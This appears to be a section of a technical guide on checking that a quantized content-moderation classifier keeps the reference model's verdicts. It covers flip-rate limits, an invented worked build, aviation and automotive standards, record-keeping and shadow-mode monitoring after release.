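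The operator considers it 20 times as bad to pass a harmful message as to block a harmless one, so 30 missed messages weigh as much as 600 false alarms. With 990,000 harmless messages a day, the limit on the false-alarm flip rate is 600 / 990,000, or about 0.06%. This is five times stricter than the limit for missed harm because harmless messages are 99 times as common, which outweighs the much smaller damage from each false alarm. A team that used 0.3% for both limits would accept almost 3,000 wrongly blocked messages a day.

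The same figures give a limit on flips in the probe set. Thirty missed-harm flips and 600 false-alarm flips are 0.063% of traffic. If the probes are a random sample of the 1% of messages closest to the threshold, and nearly all flips happen there, the limit for both kinds combined is about 6.3% of the probes, or 12 of 200.

Timeouts count toward the 30 harmful messages a day that the operator accepts missing. If 0.1% of requests time out and the service then passes those messages, 10 harmful messages a day get through, a third of the limit.

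The most severe harms need their own limit. Suppose 200 of the daily harmful messages are threats to life, and the operator accepts one missed threat every five days. The limit is then 0.1%, and the team must test 2,995 threats with no flips to show that the build meets it. If the team can't collect that many, it can send borderline threats to the reference model instead.

The team should also check that a good build is likely to pass. With 3,000 harmful messages, a 0.3% limit allows three missed-harm flips, because a fourth raises the upper bound to about 0.305%. A build with a true flip rate of 0.1% would pass only 65% of the time. With 6,000 messages, the test allows ten flips and the same build passes 96% of the time. The limits also have to be higher than the rate at which the reference's own verdicts change between runs. If changing the batch size flips 0.5% of those verdicts, the reference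 would fail the test.

The tester can also derive a limit from the accuracy that the deployed model must reach. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, calculate how far a model's outputs can move before it misses such a requirement. Suppose a service must catch 90% of harmful messages and the reference catches 92%. The tester lowers the reference's logit for every harmful message by the same amount, and gradually increases that amount until the share caught falls to 90%. If that happens at 0.4 logit, any build whose logits stay within 0.4 of the reference's will catch at least 90% of these messages.

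Valot and colleagues tested their approach on two helicopter models that predict quantities, not classes. For the model that estimates the aircraft's weight, the strictest of eight accuracy requirements allowed an output error of up to 0.008. On 4,288 samples, the FP16 version passed with a maximum error of 0.003, while the BF16 version failed with errors of up to 0.02.

This kind of budget protects the share of harmful messages caught but not individual verdicts. In the 90% example, it would allow 60 missed-harm flips in 3,000 messages, while the 0.3% limit would allow three.

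### An invented build from start to finish

The invented service runs its text classifier in FP32 on GPUs and wants to run it in INT8 on cheaper CPU servers, using static quantization. Its harmful messages are split equally among English, French and German. The team adopts the limits above and adds a 1% limit on missed-harm flips for each language and each of four harm categories. The control runs and the unquantized export produce no flips. The percentages in the two right-hand columns are upper bounds.

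| Check | Limit | First build | Repaired build, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm flips | 0.06% | 5 in 30,000 (0.035%) | 4 in 30,000 (0.031%) |
| Missed-harm flips | 0.3% | **6 in 3,000 (0.39%)** | 5 in 6,000 (0.18%) |
| Missed-harm flips, worst language | 1% | 4 in 1,000 (0.91%) | 2 in 2,000 (0.31%) |
| Missed-harm flips, worst category | 1% | 2 in 750 (0.84%) | 2 in 1,500 (0.42%) |
| Borderline probes | 12 in 200 | 4 | 3 |
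| Missed-harm flips, altered messages | 1% | 3 in 1,000 (0.77%) | 2 in 1,000 (0.63%) |
| Invalid scores | none | none | none |
| Timeouts or changed verdicts at peak load | none | not run | none |
| Missed-harm flips on an older processor | 0.3% | not run | 6 in 6,000 (0.20%) |

The first build has the same accuracy as the reference. It misses six harmful messages that the reference caught and catches six that the reference missed. On harmless messages, it makes five new errors and corrects five old ones. McNemar's test on the harmful messages gives p = 0.61, so there is no sign that the build is worse.

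The converted classifier still fails because the upper bound on its missed-harm flip rate is 0.39%, although the observed rate is only 0.2%. The data are compatible with as many as 39 missed messages a day, more than the 30 the operator accepts.

The team limited flips rather than net loss because the people who receive the six newly missed messages gain nothing from the six newly caught ones. The two groups cancel out in the accuracy figure, so a team that cares only about the total could limit the net loss instead.

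The failure doesn't prove that the true rate is above 0.3%. If the team had planned for 10,000 harmful messages and seen 20 flips, the observed rate would be the same 0.2%, but the upper bound would be 0.29%, so the build would pass. The team can't add 7,000 messages now, though, because it has already seen the result.

Four of the six missed messages are in German. This is weak evidence of a language effect, because one of the three languages would have four or more of the six misses about 30% of the time by chance. The team therefore compares score errors, which it has for all 3,000 messages, and finds that they are three times as large in German as in English. The range-calibration sample contained only English messages, so the team adds French and German messages, including harmful ones, and quantizes the model again.

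On the original 3,000 harmful messages, the repaired build makes one missed-harm flip. The team doesn't count this result, because it used those messages to find the fault. It collects new inputs for every check and doubles the number of harmful ones, so that a good build is less likely to fail by chance. The build makes five missed-harm flips on the 6,000 new harmful messages. This gives an upper bound of 0.18% on the flip rate, or 18 messages a day, and the build passes.

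The team also records that this was its second attempt. If it tested five builds whose true rate was exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one passing could reach 23%. A team that expects several attempts can use a stricter confidence level for each. The repaired build would also pass at 97.5% confidence, with an upper bound of 0.19%.

### What existing standards and benchmarks require

Standards bodies wrote the closest existing requirements for aircraft and cars, not for content moderation. The most detailed come from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning. EASA expects a company to do the following:

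- Set tolerances for comparing the converted model's outputs with the trained model's.
- Identify every conversion and optimization step, and confirm that none affects the model's behaviour, taking the tolerances into account. An optimization that does affect behaviour has to go back through the checks on the trained model.
- Evaluate the converted model on the test set, and check that it is stable under noise and robust in adverse conditions.
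- Assess how the training platform differs from the platform used to verify the converted model, unless it verifies all the model's properties on the target hardware.

EASA comes closest to protecting individual decisions because its tolerances apply to the model's outputs as well as its accuracy. But the company chooses the tolerances, and EASA doesn't limit how many decisions may change.

Issue 02 is guidance from March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. In a September conference paper, EASA still described it as proposed. The agency also published draft specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act.

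A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing an aviation standard called ARP6983 or ED-324. In August 2025, the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the draft standard's main aim for implementation is "semantics preservation" on the final hardware. The draft leaves this open to interpretation, and Valot and colleagues take it to mean that the deployed model must still meet the accuracy requirements that the trained model met. On that reading, any number of individual decisions may change as long as overall accuracy still meets the requirements. At the strictest of the four levels they describe, the deployed model's outputs match the original's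 bit for bit, which would preserve every decision in the test data.

The ONNX safety-related profile deals with an earlier problem, that two tools can interpret the same model file differently. Valot and colleagues point out that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack critical details and don't specify what happens when a result is too large for the number format. The SONNX working group wants to remove such ambiguities. Jenn's *SONNX* presented the group's first results at a 2026 conference, and Critical Software, a company in the group, describes the profile as work in progress. A finished profile could prevent some converter faults, but a team would still have to measure how many verdicts quantization changed.

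ISO/PAS 8800, the *Road vehicles* specification that ISO published in December 2024, covers safety requirements, data quality, tools, verification and the evidence for a safety argument. Its purpose is to show that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and its published scope does not mention model conversion or changes in individual decisions. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and the catalogue lists two follow-up projects as abandoned.

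MLPerf, a series of speed benchmarks for AI hardware, lets companies quantize the models to make them faster. AMD, for example, ran Llama 2 70B with 4-bit floating-point numbers in its submission to version 6.0. Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) explains that in the stricter of two tiers, a speed result counts only if the output quality stays within 0.1% of the reference model's target.

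This rule is strict about the total score but doesn't limit flips. The 8-bit build of the decision model Clef-flash would easily pass such a test because its new errors and corrections almost cancelled out.

### What to record and when to test again

EASA wants companies to keep datasets and data-processing tools under version control, so that someone else can reproduce the result. For a converted classifier, the record should contain:

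- **The files:** hashes of the weights, tokenizer, prompt template and deployed file, plus a copy of the deployed file. Rebuilding it from the same source may give different verdicts.
- **The setup:** versions of the converter, runtime, compiler and drivers, with all settings, for both the reference and the build.
- **The range-calibration data:** the sample inputs and the ranges recorded from them.
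- **The limits:** their values, the reasons for them and the date the team chose them, along with every failed attempt.
- **The results for each input:** its label, language and category, both scores, both verdicts, the device and the batch size. For a guard model, the team should also keep the full text of the output.

The results for each input are the most useful part later, because they let the team recount flips at a new threshold and check whether the same inputs flip in the next build.

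| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, prompt template or harm category | The safety evaluation, then all ten steps |
| New runtime, compiler or driver | All ten steps |
| New range-calibration sample, or a rebuild from the same source | Step 1 and steps 4 to 10 |
| New type of processor or phone | Step 10 |
| New batch size or serving software | Steps 2 and 9 |
| New threshold | A recount from the saved scores, then step 6 with new probes |
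| New language or kind of message in traffic | Steps 4 and 5 with fresh inputs, after recalculating the limits |

On phones, some of these changes happen without the team's involvement, because an operating system update can replace a driver. After each update, the app can run the classifier on a few stored test messages and report any score that has changed.

### Running both versions after release

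The safest way to start is in *shadow mode*. The reference keeps making the decisions while the build scores a copy of the traffic, so a bad build affects nobody. If 0.03% of verdicts flip, a week of shadow running at the invented service produces about 2,100 flips, and reviewers can label a random sample of them. The team then lets the build decide for a small share of users before switching everyone over.

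After the switch, the build makes the live decisions, and the reference rescores a sample of its traffic. The sample has to include messages that the build passed, because moderators don't see those messages and a missed-harm flip usually goes unnoticed. False alarms are easier to notice because they lead to complaints and appeals.

A random 1% sample of the invented service's traffic contains 10,000 messages a day. If both flip rates are at their limits, the sample contains about six false-alarm flips a day but only one missed-harm flip every three days. A rise in false alarms would therefore show up within days, while a rise in missed harm would take weeks to detect.

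To find missed harm sooner, the service can also send every message that scores just below the threshold to the reference. If these messages make up 1% of traffic, that adds 10,000 reference runs a day. The random sample is still necessary because only it can reveal flips far from the threshold.

To detect changes faster, each production server scores a fixed set of a few hundred messages every hour, always in the same batches, and compares the scores with stored ones. The scores should match exactly. If they don't, something in the software or hardware has changed, and the team learns this before any user complains and without labelling anything.

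EASA expects aviation companies to record enough operational data to determine when and how severely a system deviated from expected behaviour, and to track trends over time. A moderation service can do much of this by logging the score, verdict and build hash for every message, while keeping the text of only the sampled messages.

The team should also decide in advance when to switch back. One workable rule is to return to the reference as soon as the lower confidence bound on either flip rate is above its limit, which is strong evidence that the build is too unreliable. A team that checks every day needs bounds that allow for repeated checks, like those in ProCerDCL. The team also has to keep the reference ready to run at full scale until the build has run long enough to rule out a missed-harm flip rate above the limit.
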